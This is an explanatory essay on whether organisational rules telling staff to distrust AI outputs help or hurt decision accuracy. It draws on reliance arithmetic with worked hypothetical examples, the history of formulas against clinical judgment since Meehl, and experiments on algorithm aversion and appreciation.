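# Do blanket rules against trusting AI outputs help or hurt decision quality?

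## What counts as a blanket rule and how to measure its effect

Some organisations set a blanket rule for how far their staff may rely on artificial intelligence (AI). Such a rule applies equally to all AI outputs in a setting, whatever the task, the model's record or the case. For example, a hospital might forbid chatbots on its wards, or a firm might tell its staff to distrust everything a chatbot produces.

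Supporters of blanket rules worry that people will accept wrong answers because a machine produced them, while critics worry that people will reject right ones. Both mistakes happen, so whether a rule helps depends on how many of each it adds or removes and how much harm each does. Researchers usually measure the result as accuracy, the share of decisions that are right.

### Four kinds of rule, and the alternatives

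The strictest blanket rule bans staff from using the tool at all. A softer rule lets them look at an output but not rely on it. For example, a caseworker may read an AI summary of a file but must base the decision on the file itself. Many laws and policies require a human to make every decision, however good the machine is. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies on human oversight. The European Union's data protection law, for instance, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Canada's government requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. The mildest blanket rule is a warning on every output, such as a note under each answer that the AI can make mistakes.

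Only a ban keeps people from seeing the AI's output. A rule that lets people see the output but forbids relying on it resembles a ban on paper, but people can't forget an answer on demand, so the output may still influence them much as ordinary advice would. Requiring a human to make the decision determines who signs off, but not how often that person follows the AI.

There are three other policies. Under full deference, the organisation always follows the AI. Calibrated reliance means following AI advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. Selective automation lets the AI decide the cases on which it is confident and sends the rest to people. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) simulated a form of selective automation that used the AI's answer when the probabilities of its top two answers were far apart, and otherwise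 kept the person's answer. It reports that this policy scored higher than the arrangements participants actually worked under, but the simulation reused their existing responses, so it is more a benchmark than a test. A confidence threshold also can't catch errors that the model makes with high confidence.

### Reliance, bias and discrimination

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress the difference in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, because people can trust a system and overrule it, or distrust it and follow it anyway. A warning acts on trust, but it alters decisions only if it changes reliance.

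Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. The same person can do both in the same day. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing contrary evidence, produces over-reliance. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgment to an algorithm that performs at least as well, produces under-reliance.

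Discrimination here means the ability to tell right advice from wrong advice, which is separate from a general readiness to accept advice. Someone who accepts nine out of ten outputs has the same acceptance rate whether they identified the one bad output or rejected one at random.

### The accounting for a two-option decision

Take a decision with two options, such as granting or refusing a loan. Four numbers describe what happens:

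- *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right.
- *h* is the accuracy of the person working alone.
- *f* is the share of right advice that the person follows.
- *c* is the share of wrong-advice cases that the person still gets right.

Accuracy with advice is then

*a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

Accuracy is *h* under a ban and *a* under full deference, because a person who defers fully follows all the advice, right or wrong.

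In a hypothetical example, the AI is right in 85% of cases and the person alone in 75%. When shown the AI's advice, the person follows 90% of the right advice (*f* = 0.90) and decides correctly in 40% of the cases where the advice is wrong (*c* = 0.40). Out of 100 cases, the person makes 76.5 correct decisions when the AI is right (100 × 0.85 × 0.90) and 6 when it is wrong (100 × 0.15 × 0.40). Suppose the organisation then adds a general warning that makes people more suspicious, so *f* drops to 0.75 and *c* rises to 0.60.

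| Arrangement | Right advice followed (*f*) | Wrong-advice cases still right (*c*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the tool | no advice | no advice | 75% |
| Advice | 90% | 40% | 82.5% |
| Advice with a general warning | 75% | 60% | 72.75% |
| Full deference | 100% | 0% | 85% |

The warning led people to catch 50% more wrong answers, as its designers intended. Accuracy still fell by almost ten points because people also rejected more of the right advice, which was far more common than wrong advice.

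The break-even condition follows directly. Added distrust costs *a* times the loss in *f*, and it earns (1 − *a*) times the gain in *c*. It pays only if

gain in *c* ÷ loss in *f* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*).

With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7. The warning in the example gained 20 points of *c* for 15 points of *f*, a ratio of 1.3. Even a warning that led people to catch every error could raise *c* by only 60 points, which would offset a fall in *f* of at most about 10.6 points.

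The bar rises with the AI's accuracy. It is 1 for an AI that is right half the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. When the AI is right less than half the time, distrusting it does little harm. The five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used advice that was usually wrong, and a ban would have greatly helped participants who had access to it and no financial incentive to be accurate. They were correct 27.5% of the time, against 75.9% for participants without access or an incentive.

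The 72.75% score under a warning in the invented example is questionable, because a person who responded to the warning by ignoring the tool would score 75%, the same as under the ban. To score 72.75%, the warned person must do worse with the advice than without it. If their unaided skill is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, they do no better than they would alone when it is right, and worse than alone when it is wrong. This could happen to people who see the recommendation before forming their own view, and so have no independent answer to fall back on. But where the AI is the better judge, a general warning is more likely to lower the score from 82.5% towards 75%, and caution alone doesn't explain a score below the ban's.

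The rule "distrust every output" shouldn't be taken literally. When there are only two options, rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one, so a person who always did that would be right only in the 15% of cases where the AI is wrong.

### Why counting accepted errors misleads

Without the warning, the person in the example makes 17.5 errors per 100 decisions, 9 from accepting wrong advice and 8.5 from rejecting right advice. A manager who reviewed those errors would see slightly more over-reliance than under-reliance and might well order a warning. But the person would make fewer errors by accepting all the advice, which would remove the 8.5 wrong rejections and add only 6 wrong acceptances.

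Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found a contradiction in the research literature. In many experiments, people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, yet most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests too much. (A later meta-analysis found that human–AI combinations do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.) They split the loss into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. Their baseline is whichever scores higher, the person alone or the AI alone. That is also a fair standard for a blanket rule, since beating only the weaker of the two is not much of an achievement.

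*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates how often people follow AI advice from how well they choose when to follow it. In its example, an AI is right in 7 out of 10 cases and a person follows it in 7 out of 10. The person's final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven they pick. If they cannot tell right advice from wrong, their expected accuracy is 58%, and it rises linearly as they follow the AI more often, up to a maximum of 70%, the AI's own accuracy.

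They also derive a floor for the acceptance rate. If people follow less than 2*a* − 1 of the advice, they cannot be more accurate than the AI, however well they choose which advice to follow. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the floor is 80%. In the invented example, it is 70%, and the warning lowers overall acceptance from 85.5% to 69.75%, just below the floor.

### Readiness to accept and the power to tell

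Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick a signal out of noise, explains why general distrust is so imprecise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who oversee AI. Each piece of advice raises some doubt, and the person rejects the advice if that doubt exceeds a threshold. Wrong advice tends to raise more doubt than right advice, but the two ranges overlap.

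*Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the formal counterpart of discrimination and measures how far apart the two ranges lie. *Response bias* describes where the person's threshold sits. A general warning lowers the threshold, so the person rejects more advice, both wrong and right. The invented figures fit this description, since the person rejects more advice after the warning but is no better at telling right from wrong, with *d′* at 1.03 before the warning and 0.93 after it.

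If both ranges have the same spread, as is usually assumed, the best threshold for someone with a *d′* of 1.03 and an AI that is right 85% of the time leads them to follow nearly 99% of the right advice and catch only about 12% of the wrong advice. Their accuracy would then be 85.6%, and the unwarned person was already more suspicious than this threshold requires.

Better discrimination avoids the trade-off because it moves the two ranges apart. Suppose each output came with a link to its source document instead of a warning, and this raised *c* from 0.40 to 0.60 while *f* stayed at 0.90. Accuracy would be 85.5%, higher than under full deference. The share of errors caught would rise by 20 percentage points, as it did with the warning, but users would not reject any more correct outputs.

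Real data suggest that both quantities matter. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 41,800 choices from ten datasets, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases, people disagreed with the AI when it was right, and they adopted its answer 34% of the time. In another 13%, they disagreed when it was wrong, and they kept their own answer 80% of the time. They therefore made about 14 wrong decisions in every hundred by refusing right advice and avoided about 10 by refusing wrong advice. On average, these people would have decided better by accepting the AI's advice more often, even though they had not been warned against trusting it.

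The remedy differs from task to task, though. For fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people did barely better than chance, Berger and colleagues conclude that accepting more advice would have helped a great deal. For book reviews, where people scored 88% and the AI 84%, accepting more or less advice overall would have helped little, and only getting better at telling good advice from bad could have made much difference. The AI's explanations did not reliably improve that ability.

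The break-even bar in their figures depends on which cases are counted. It is 21 ÷ 13, or about 1.6, for rates that count only disagreements, and 3.3 for *f* and *c*, which also include cases where the person would have reached the AI's answer unprompted. A reader who applies one bar to the other kind of rate will misjudge the rule. Researchers can separate the two kinds of case by asking for the person's own answer first, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis did, but people may then cling to their first guess. Nearly all those experiments also recruited novices, so they can establish less about doctors or judges.

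In theory, a ban can improve decisions even when the AI is informative. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a doctor who treats an AI recommendation as independent confirmation although it rests partly on test results the doctor has already read, and so counts the same evidence twice. When the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, the double counting does more harm than the new information does good, so withholding the recommendation gives better decisions. Once the AI is good enough, showing the recommendation helps, and in the model a still better AI should eventually decide alone. When the overlap is heavy, advice is never the best arrangement, and as the AI improves, the best policy switches directly from the doctor deciding alone to the AI deciding alone.

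### Unequal costs and checking time

The sums so far treat every error as equally bad. If accepting wrong advice is *k* times as bad as rejecting right advice, the bar falls to *a* ÷ ((1 − *a*) × *k*), and the invented warning does more good than harm once *k* exceeds 4.25. Many settings could meet that figure, but how bad a mistake is usually depends on the outcome, not on who made it. A missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, whoever was responsible. A uniform warning makes people doubt the AI's alarms as well as its all-clears, so it can lead to missed tumours as easily as false alarms. Finer-grained designs have the same problem. In selective prediction, the AI hides its output on doubtful cases and the person decides those unaided. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found less harm in total but more false negatives, where the decision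 missed a condition that was present.

Time also affects the calculation. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models a user who is penalized for a wrong decision and, separately, for solving the task unaided. A rational user accepts the recommendation only when accepting has the higher expected utility. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) expresses such trade-offs in minutes. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth having only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

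The best argument for erring towards distrust comes from the same model. Suppose a faulty draft takes five minutes on average to detect, ten to repair, and 600 to clean up after if it goes unnoticed. Checking saves time unless fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. If the tool's error rate is well above that, a worker who thinks it ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, while one who thinks it ten times less reliable loses about 7. But distrust in Lijo's model means checking for longer, which finds errors without discarding good drafts. A warning that only makes people reject more drafts doesn't do that.

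Whether checking is practical depends on the work. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool is worth using under full review when checking takes much less effort than producing the output, as in copying fields out of documents, but not when checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. Workers and their employers may also weigh that effort differently. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show that a worker who is poor at spotting errors can rationally hand tasks to the AI and skip the checking, because the worker bears the effort of checking while the institution bears much of the loss from errors. This choice involves no bias, and such a worker would learn nothing new from a reminder that the AI makes mistakes.

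## Statistical formulas against clinical judgment since 1954

How much a blanket rule hurts decisions depends on how accurate the machine is and how accurate people are without it. Long before modern AI existed, psychologists were comparing the accuracy of simple formulas with that of human judgment. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which defined the question for this research. He asked whether a formula or a person's judgment predicts better from the facts of a case, such as test scores, a criminal record or interview notes.

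In clinical prediction, a person considers the facts, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a forecast or diagnosis by judgment. The term covers parole boards and admissions committees as well as doctors. In statistical prediction, a fixed formula or table turns the recorded facts into a forecast, and anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. Meehl asked how to combine facts, not which facts to collect. A formula can include a psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn if someone records it as a rating.

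Many practitioners replied that they used both formulas and clinical judgment, so they didn't have to choose between them. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, answer with the example of an applicant to dental school. If the formula predicts that he will do well and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the school can't both admit and reject him, so it has to know which forecast is more often right.

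### What makes the comparison fair

In a fair test, researchers give the person and the formula the same information about the same cases, and score both against outcomes that became known later. If the cases differed, one set might have been easier. Without known outcomes, researchers could measure only how often the person and the formula agreed.

The formula also has to work on new cases. A formula fitted to 200 past patients will partly reflect chance patterns among those 200, so its score on them will overstate its accuracy on new patients. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, list the usual safeguards. Researchers test the formula on a fresh sample, give every factor equal weight so that no weights need fitting, or use a sample so large that chance patterns hardly matter.

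Researchers often broke the rule about equal information, but in the clinicians' favour. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl collected, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and in none did the formula have more. The formula's wins are therefore more convincing, while the clinicians' wins are harder to interpret because the extra information might have helped the formula just as much.

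Perhaps the earliest comparison appeared in 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people paroled in Illinois. For each person, he simply counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and number of previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

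In a 1943 study, Theodore Sarbin compared counsellors' predictions of new college students' grades with those of a statistical formula. The formula used only an aptitude test score and the student's school grades. The counsellors had both of those plus further test results, an eight-page form about the student's life and their own interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

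The gap was much wider in a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia. A 30-item scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, while the psychiatric staff identified 52% and 49%. Many of the items were impressions that psychiatrists ordinarily formed in their work, so the scale did not use a better kind of evidence than the staff had. The staff also judged how well the treatment had worked, which probably made their forecasts look more accurate than they were.

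### The size of the advantage

In 1954, Meehl found about 20 studies comparing statistical formulas with clinical judgment, and in all but one the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. Grove and Meehl attributed the exception to inflated statistics in that study's original paper.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) later pooled 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 65. A clear difference meant one about as large as the difference between 50% and 60% accuracy. (The earlier summary by Grove and Meehl gave the counts as 64, 8 and 64.)

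The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, such as a field or a type of clinician. Grove and Meehl suspect they resulted from a mixture of chance and the clinicians' extra information. If the two methods were equally good, clinicians should have clearly won about as often as formulas did.

Grove and Meehl also count the ties in the formula's favour, because formulas are usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that deciding about a patient in a case conference at the Veterans Administration cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But in the ties, which make up nearly half the studies, an organisation that banned the formula would have lost little accuracy.

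Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked only at mental health practitioners. They drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies covering 56 years of research. Formulas were somewhat more accurate overall, and 13% more accurate in the most stringent sample, which supplied 48 of the effects. The advantage varied with the type of prediction, the setting where researchers gathered the data, the type of formula and the amount of information available to practitioners and formulas. For violent or criminal behaviour it was 17%, according to a summary by Palo Alto University. A particular hospital or court therefore can't work out how much it would gain from an average of 10% or 13%.

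### Why formulas do better

Clinicians are inconsistent and may weigh the same facts differently on different occasions, which adds error without adding information. Psychologists can separate this random part of a clinician's judgments from two consistent parts. One is the part that a weighted sum of the recorded facts would reproduce, and the other is a remainder that might reflect intuition about how facts combine. Dawes and colleagues report that only the weighted-sum part correlates with actual outcomes. If the intuitive part carries no information about the outcome, letting a clinician adjust a formula by intuition will not improve its predictions.

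In a study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and gave each patient an overall severity rating. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived. A formula that combined their nine feature ratings did predict survival, though modestly, which shows that the pathologists had noticed useful information but had not combined it well.

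Vivid detail can also mislead people, because a striking moment in an interview comes to mind easily and gets more weight than it deserves. A formula gives it a fixed weight or none. Parole interviewers in Pennsylvania rated prisoners on their prospects and their risk of future crime. In a one-year follow-up, none of the ratings predicted any of the outcomes, and the largest correlation was 0.06. A formula based on offence type, past convictions and breaches of prison rules, all of which the interviewers could also see, had a weak but better correlation of 0.22.

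Researchers in that study could follow only the people the parole board released. The board granted parole in about 85% of cases, nearly always on the interviewer's recommendation, and the interviewers may have been good at spotting the few who should stay in prison. Dawes and colleagues accept that a critic can find an explanation like this for most single studies, but object that each study needs a different one.

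Formulas also have the advantage of feedback. Their developers fit them to known outcomes and can refit them as more come in, while few clinicians learn what became of their patients. A dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, shows how much this can matter. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?*, recount how lay people in a study by Dressel and Farid (2018) read descriptions of real defendants and predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. But those participants learned after each of 50 predictions whether they had been right. In a new study by Lin and colleagues (2020), risk assessment tools clearly beat participants who got no feedback.

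Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, found that weighted sums of factors beat clinical intuition even when nobody had optimised the weights. He called these formulas improper linear models. In some, he weighted every factor equally. In others, he chose the weights at random but kept their direction, so that more past convictions still meant higher risk.

The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose two factors are on the same scale and correlate at 0.5, as school grades and test scores might. If one formula gives the first factor three times the weight of the second and another weights them equally, their scores correlate at 0.96, so they rank people in almost the same order. If the other formula instead gives the second factor triple weight, the scores still correlate at 0.85. Most of the benefit therefore comes from choosing sensible factors and applying them consistently.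 Good weights still help, and Grove and Meehl found that optimised formulas did better than plain sums.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the standard example of when to overrule a formula. A sociologist's equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. It would be absurd for the sociologist to stick with 84% after learning that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast.

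The example also shows how strong such a fact has to be. Before the news, the odds are 84 to 16, or 5.25 to 1, that the professor will go. For overriding the formula to be the better bet, the new fact must be more than 5.25 times as likely to turn up when the formula is wrong as when it is right. A general warning has to meet the same threshold, *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). A hip cast easily meets it because, as Grove and Meehl point out, anyone can see the cast and everyone knows what it does to a person's movements. A parole officer's feeling that a prisoner has reformed probably doesn't, because we can rarely be certain of a person's character or motives, or of how they will affect what the person does.

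They then infer from the overall record that clinicians who depart from the formula are wrong more often than right. When a decision has two options and the clinician disagrees with the formula, exactly one of them is right. If clinicians were right in most of those disagreements, they would be more accurate than the formula overall, and they generally are not.

Clinicians are sometimes right to override a formula, but they also disagree with formulas because they weigh ordinary facts badly, and these disagreements may outnumber the few justified overrides. Suppose a formula is right in 70 cases out of 100 and a clinician in 60. They disagree in 30 cases, and the clinician is right in 10 of them. Suppose five of the 30 involve a real "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, and the clinician is right in four of those five. Overall accuracy then depends on who decides the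 other 25 disagreements.

| Policy in the invented example | Right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| Clinician decides every case | 60 |
| Clinician decides, but must ignore broken legs | 57 |
| Formula decides every case | 70 |
| Formula decides, except for broken legs | 73 |

Forbidding exceptional overrides makes things worse if clinicians otherwise go on judging as before, a possibility Grove and Meehl acknowledge. The best policy in the example is to follow the formula and make very few exceptions. Grove and Meehl suggest teaching clinicians to set a high threshold for overruling the formula, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether clinicians could tell real broken legs from imagined ones.

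In experiments where people saw a formula and could depart from it, they did worse than the formula alone. Hal Arkes, Dawes and a colleague asked people to pick the winner of a baseball award from pairs of candidates. They told participants, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always applying this rule would have produced 14 correct answers, but baseball experts and non-experts both averaged fewer. The experts did worse than the non-experts, apparently because they used the rule less, although they were more likely to remember who had won. Lewis Goldberg had earlier given clinicians a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis in personality test profiles, and their judgments were also less accurate than the rule. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers had tested people's use of formulas in this way in only a few contexts.

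Dawes also checked whether a formula for graduate admissions at the University of Oregon was missing exceptional people. Past records showed that it could have screened out 55% of the applicants whom the committee considered and later rejected, without losing anyone the committee accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed the screen, but he also included any others who seemed to have a special strength. Nobody noticed, and none of those added applicants got ratings high enough for a chance of admission. This shows that the formula matched the committee's choices, but not whether the committee was choosing the right students.

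The evidence up to this point favours a rule of following the validated method, except when there is a decisive fact that others can check, over case-by-case discretion. Banning the formula instead leaves every case to clinical prediction. Still, the temptation to overrule a formula is strong. People easily recall the cases in which they could have prevented its mistake and forget those in which they would have caused one, and later experiments found that seeing an algorithm err can put people off using it. Researchers have since studied how well bail judges and child-welfare screeners use their power to overrule.

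### Objections to the record

Some critics complain that researchers compared formulas with weak clinicians. The pooled studies did include novices, but Grove and Meehl found that experience and professional training made little or no difference to how clinicians fared against formulas. An exceptional clinician may well exist, but Grove and Meehl ask what would justify any particular clinician in assuming they are one. They imagine 20 studies with five clinicians each, in which one or two of the 100 clinicians beat the formula. A clinician could find out whether they belong in that group by keeping a record of their predictions and the outcomes.

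Study quality is a more serious worry, at least for predictions of crime. Viljoen and colleagues examined nine systematic reviews and the 46 primary studies of unstructured judgment behind them. Two-thirds of the primary studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws that put them at high risk of bias. Many treated an official decision, such as whether to release a patient, as a forecast of violence instead of measuring clinicians' predictions. But a board may release someone it considers risky because the law requires it to. None of the nine reviews had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgments.

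A 2025 meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, filled that gap by pooling 31 studies that had compared the two directly, covering 45,673 risk judgments. The tools' total scores predicted offending significantly better than unstructured judgments did. Poor studies may have distorted the size of the tools' advantage in the older literature, but this better test also found an advantage.

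Another objection is that formulas lack information that clinicians can get by meeting the patient. Dawes and colleagues describe an intensive-care study in which a specialist physician predicted outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The physician had examined the patients and taken their histories, while the system had only its fixed set of measurements. They propose recording what the physician noticed and adding it to the formula. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival in intensive care better than clinical judgment did.

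That remedy takes time, and a manager who must decide today may have only the old formula and some knowledge it lacks. Blattberg and Hoch (1990) studied business forecasts in which managers had such knowledge, and recommended weighting the model and the manager equally. Each forecast then moves halfway from the model's figure to the manager's, so nobody has to decide when to overrule the model. This method suits quantities such as sales better than yes-or-no decisions such as parole, and it depends on the manager having relevant knowledge that the model lacks.

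In medical diagnosis, the formulas' advantage is much less clear. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment*, found 31 studies of 13 conditions, with 46 comparisons between doctors and diagnostic rules. The rule and the doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses in 36 comparisons. The rule missed more in eight and fewer in two, and in both of those two it also raised more false alarms.

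They conclude that the differences probably come from thresholds, meaning how much suspicion it takes to call a patient ill. A doctor who sends fewer people home will miss fewer heart attacks and order more unnecessary tests. That doctor may be less accurate overall than a rule without being any worse at telling the sick from the well. Whether a hospital should prefer the doctor or the rule depends on how bad each kind of error is.

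Thresholds may not explain every difference between the rules and the doctors. In nine of the 36 comparisons where the two missed similar numbers of cases, the rule raised fewer false alarms, which looks like a real advantage. In six of the eight where the rule missed more cases, it didn't raise fewer false alarms, so the doctors seem to have been better there. Overall, the comparisons are close to a draw, and a ban on diagnostic rules would probably reduce accuracy less than a ban on formulas for predicting reoffending. The review covered rules that researchers applied separately from the doctors' judgment, so it doesn't show how well doctors would do if they used a rule themselves.

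### What carries over to language models

The general-purpose language models behind chatbots are not formulas in Meehl's sense. Grove and Meehl warned in 1996 that a computer-printed interpretation is not necessarily a statistical prediction. Even their broader category of mechanical prediction covered only procedures that give exactly the same result each time. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, or change its answer when a user rewords the question. It may still be more accurate than a person, but users can't assume it has the consistency that helped simple formulas.

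A language model also does more than the formulas did. In the classic studies, someone had already recorded the facts, and the formula only combined them. A language model may read a case file, decide what matters, summarise it and recommend a decision, and it can make mistakes at any of these steps. For example, it may mention a conviction that is not in the file. A caseworker who checks the file and finds no such conviction has a fact almost as certain as a hip cast. The recommendation might still be right for other reasons, but the caseworker now has a specific reason to reconsider it.

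Evidence from one setting is also less likely to apply in another for a chatbot than for a simple formula. Clinicians used to object that a formula developed elsewhere might not suit their own patients. Grove and Meehl replied that if a formula had beaten clinicians by 20% in several places, it would probably still be ahead after losing 10% in a new one. That reply assumes similar patients and a measured advantage. It also relies on the fact that a sum of a few sensible factors won't go far wrong even if the weights are crude. A language model has no such protection, and a good score on medical exam questions does not measure how well it sorts the patients in a particular clinic.

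Even simple risk tools often lack thorough testing. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, a validation study of a tool called OxRec, reports that researchers have tested few of the tools now in use outside the settings where they were developed. Established tools also tend to lack published figures on calibration, which is whether about 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend.

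An organisation can run the missing test itself. Grove and Meehl thought a trainee or a supervised clerk could do it by tallying hits and misses over a few hundred ordinary cases. To test a chatbot, staff would record their own answer before seeing the model's, and someone would later compare both with the outcome. Suppose the decision has two options, and staff and the model disagree in 60 of 300 cases. If the model was right in 40 of those 60, luck is a poor explanation, because two equally accurate judges would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time. A split of 35 to 25 would be weak evidence, because they would produce one at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The organisation would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier replaced the model or staff changed its instructions.

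The findings about people apply more directly to AI. Clinicians weighed facts inconsistently, seldom learned how their cases turned out, and overruled good formulas too often, and none of this depended on the kind of machine they were compared with. A manager who forbids staff to rely on a chatbot is therefore relying on human judgment, which has a poor record of its own. But that record gives no reason to think that following the chatbot would be better until someone has tested it on the task.

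## Experiments on when people reject or accept algorithmic advice

An organisation whose tests show that a model is more accurate than its staff still has to get the staff to use it. Experiments on whether people accept algorithmic advice seem to contradict each other. In some, people rejected an algorithm that was clearly better than they were. In others, they preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, or accepted wrong answers. A rule telling everyone to distrust AI would make people reject good advice more often, though it might help those who accept too much.

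### Losing faith after an error

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 people. In three of them, participants played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done, as a percentile of their class. They saw eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and a statistical model made predictions from the same facts. In the other two, participants and a model ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers.

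Four of the studies varied what participants saw first. Some saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made their own forecasts and saw how those turned out, some did both, and some did neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. In the admissions task, they made one choice for all ten forecasts that counted toward the bonus, so they could not follow the model on some applicants and overrule it on others.

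The model was more accurate than people in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task. But in all four studies, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of the participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better than the person. Even this 83% chose the model less often than people who had never seen its results, although in one study that difference could have been chance.

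Participants expected far too much of both the model and themselves. In the larger airline study, people with no experience of the task thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they would get 17 right themselves. The model actually got about 6 right, and people got about 2. People who had seen both perform expected about 16 from the model and 9 from themselves, which is still nearly twice as many for the model. Yet only their confidence in the model was lower than that of the people with no experience. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing a person err lowered confidence in that person only in the study where the person was someone other than the participant.

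People who had expected so much of the model had reason to lose some confidence in it. Their mistake was to drop it without asking whether the alternative was better. A manager who bans a chatbot after one embarrassing output may be making the same mistake, unless someone has also checked how often the staff make errors.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

The same researchers suspected that people dislike being unable to correct an algorithm when they think it is wrong. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use either the model's forecasts unchanged or only their own, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles.

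The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a later study of 816 people, 47% accepted a model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5 and 68% by up to 2. People who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors, because more of them used the model.

Letting people completely overrule the model on some forecasts worked less well. In a study of 1,040 people on the airline task, some participants could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts with their own. Of these participants, 77% accepted the model, but they were no more accurate than people given the all-or-nothing choice, partly because some made large changes.

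Another group saw every forecast and could use it however they liked. This group was clearly more accurate than the all-or-nothing group on both the maths test and the airline task. People in the all-or-nothing group who refused the model never saw its forecasts, as would happen to everyone under a ban, and they were much more likely to make very large errors. Seeing a good forecast seems to have kept people from making such errors, even when they didn't have to follow it.

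These results may not carry over to yes-or-no decisions, such as a judge's decision whether to release someone, because those can't be adjusted slightly. They also may not apply where an employer requires staff to use a model, since the participants were free to refuse it.

### Preferring an algorithm's advice to a person's

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and varied only its stated source, which was either an algorithm or other people. They measured *weight on advice*, which is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the advice. A person who guesses 143 pounds, hears 163 and settles on 153 has moved halfway, so their weight on advice is 50%.

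In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, and he weighed 164. People moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The corresponding figures were 37% and 21% for forecasts of songs' chart positions, and 38% and 26% for guesses about how much one stranger would like another as a date.

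The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for specialists in judgment and decision-making, to predict the dating result. On average, the academics wrongly expected people to give more weight to human advice. If specialists can make this mistake, a manager should check whether staff trust AI too much before writing a warning against it.

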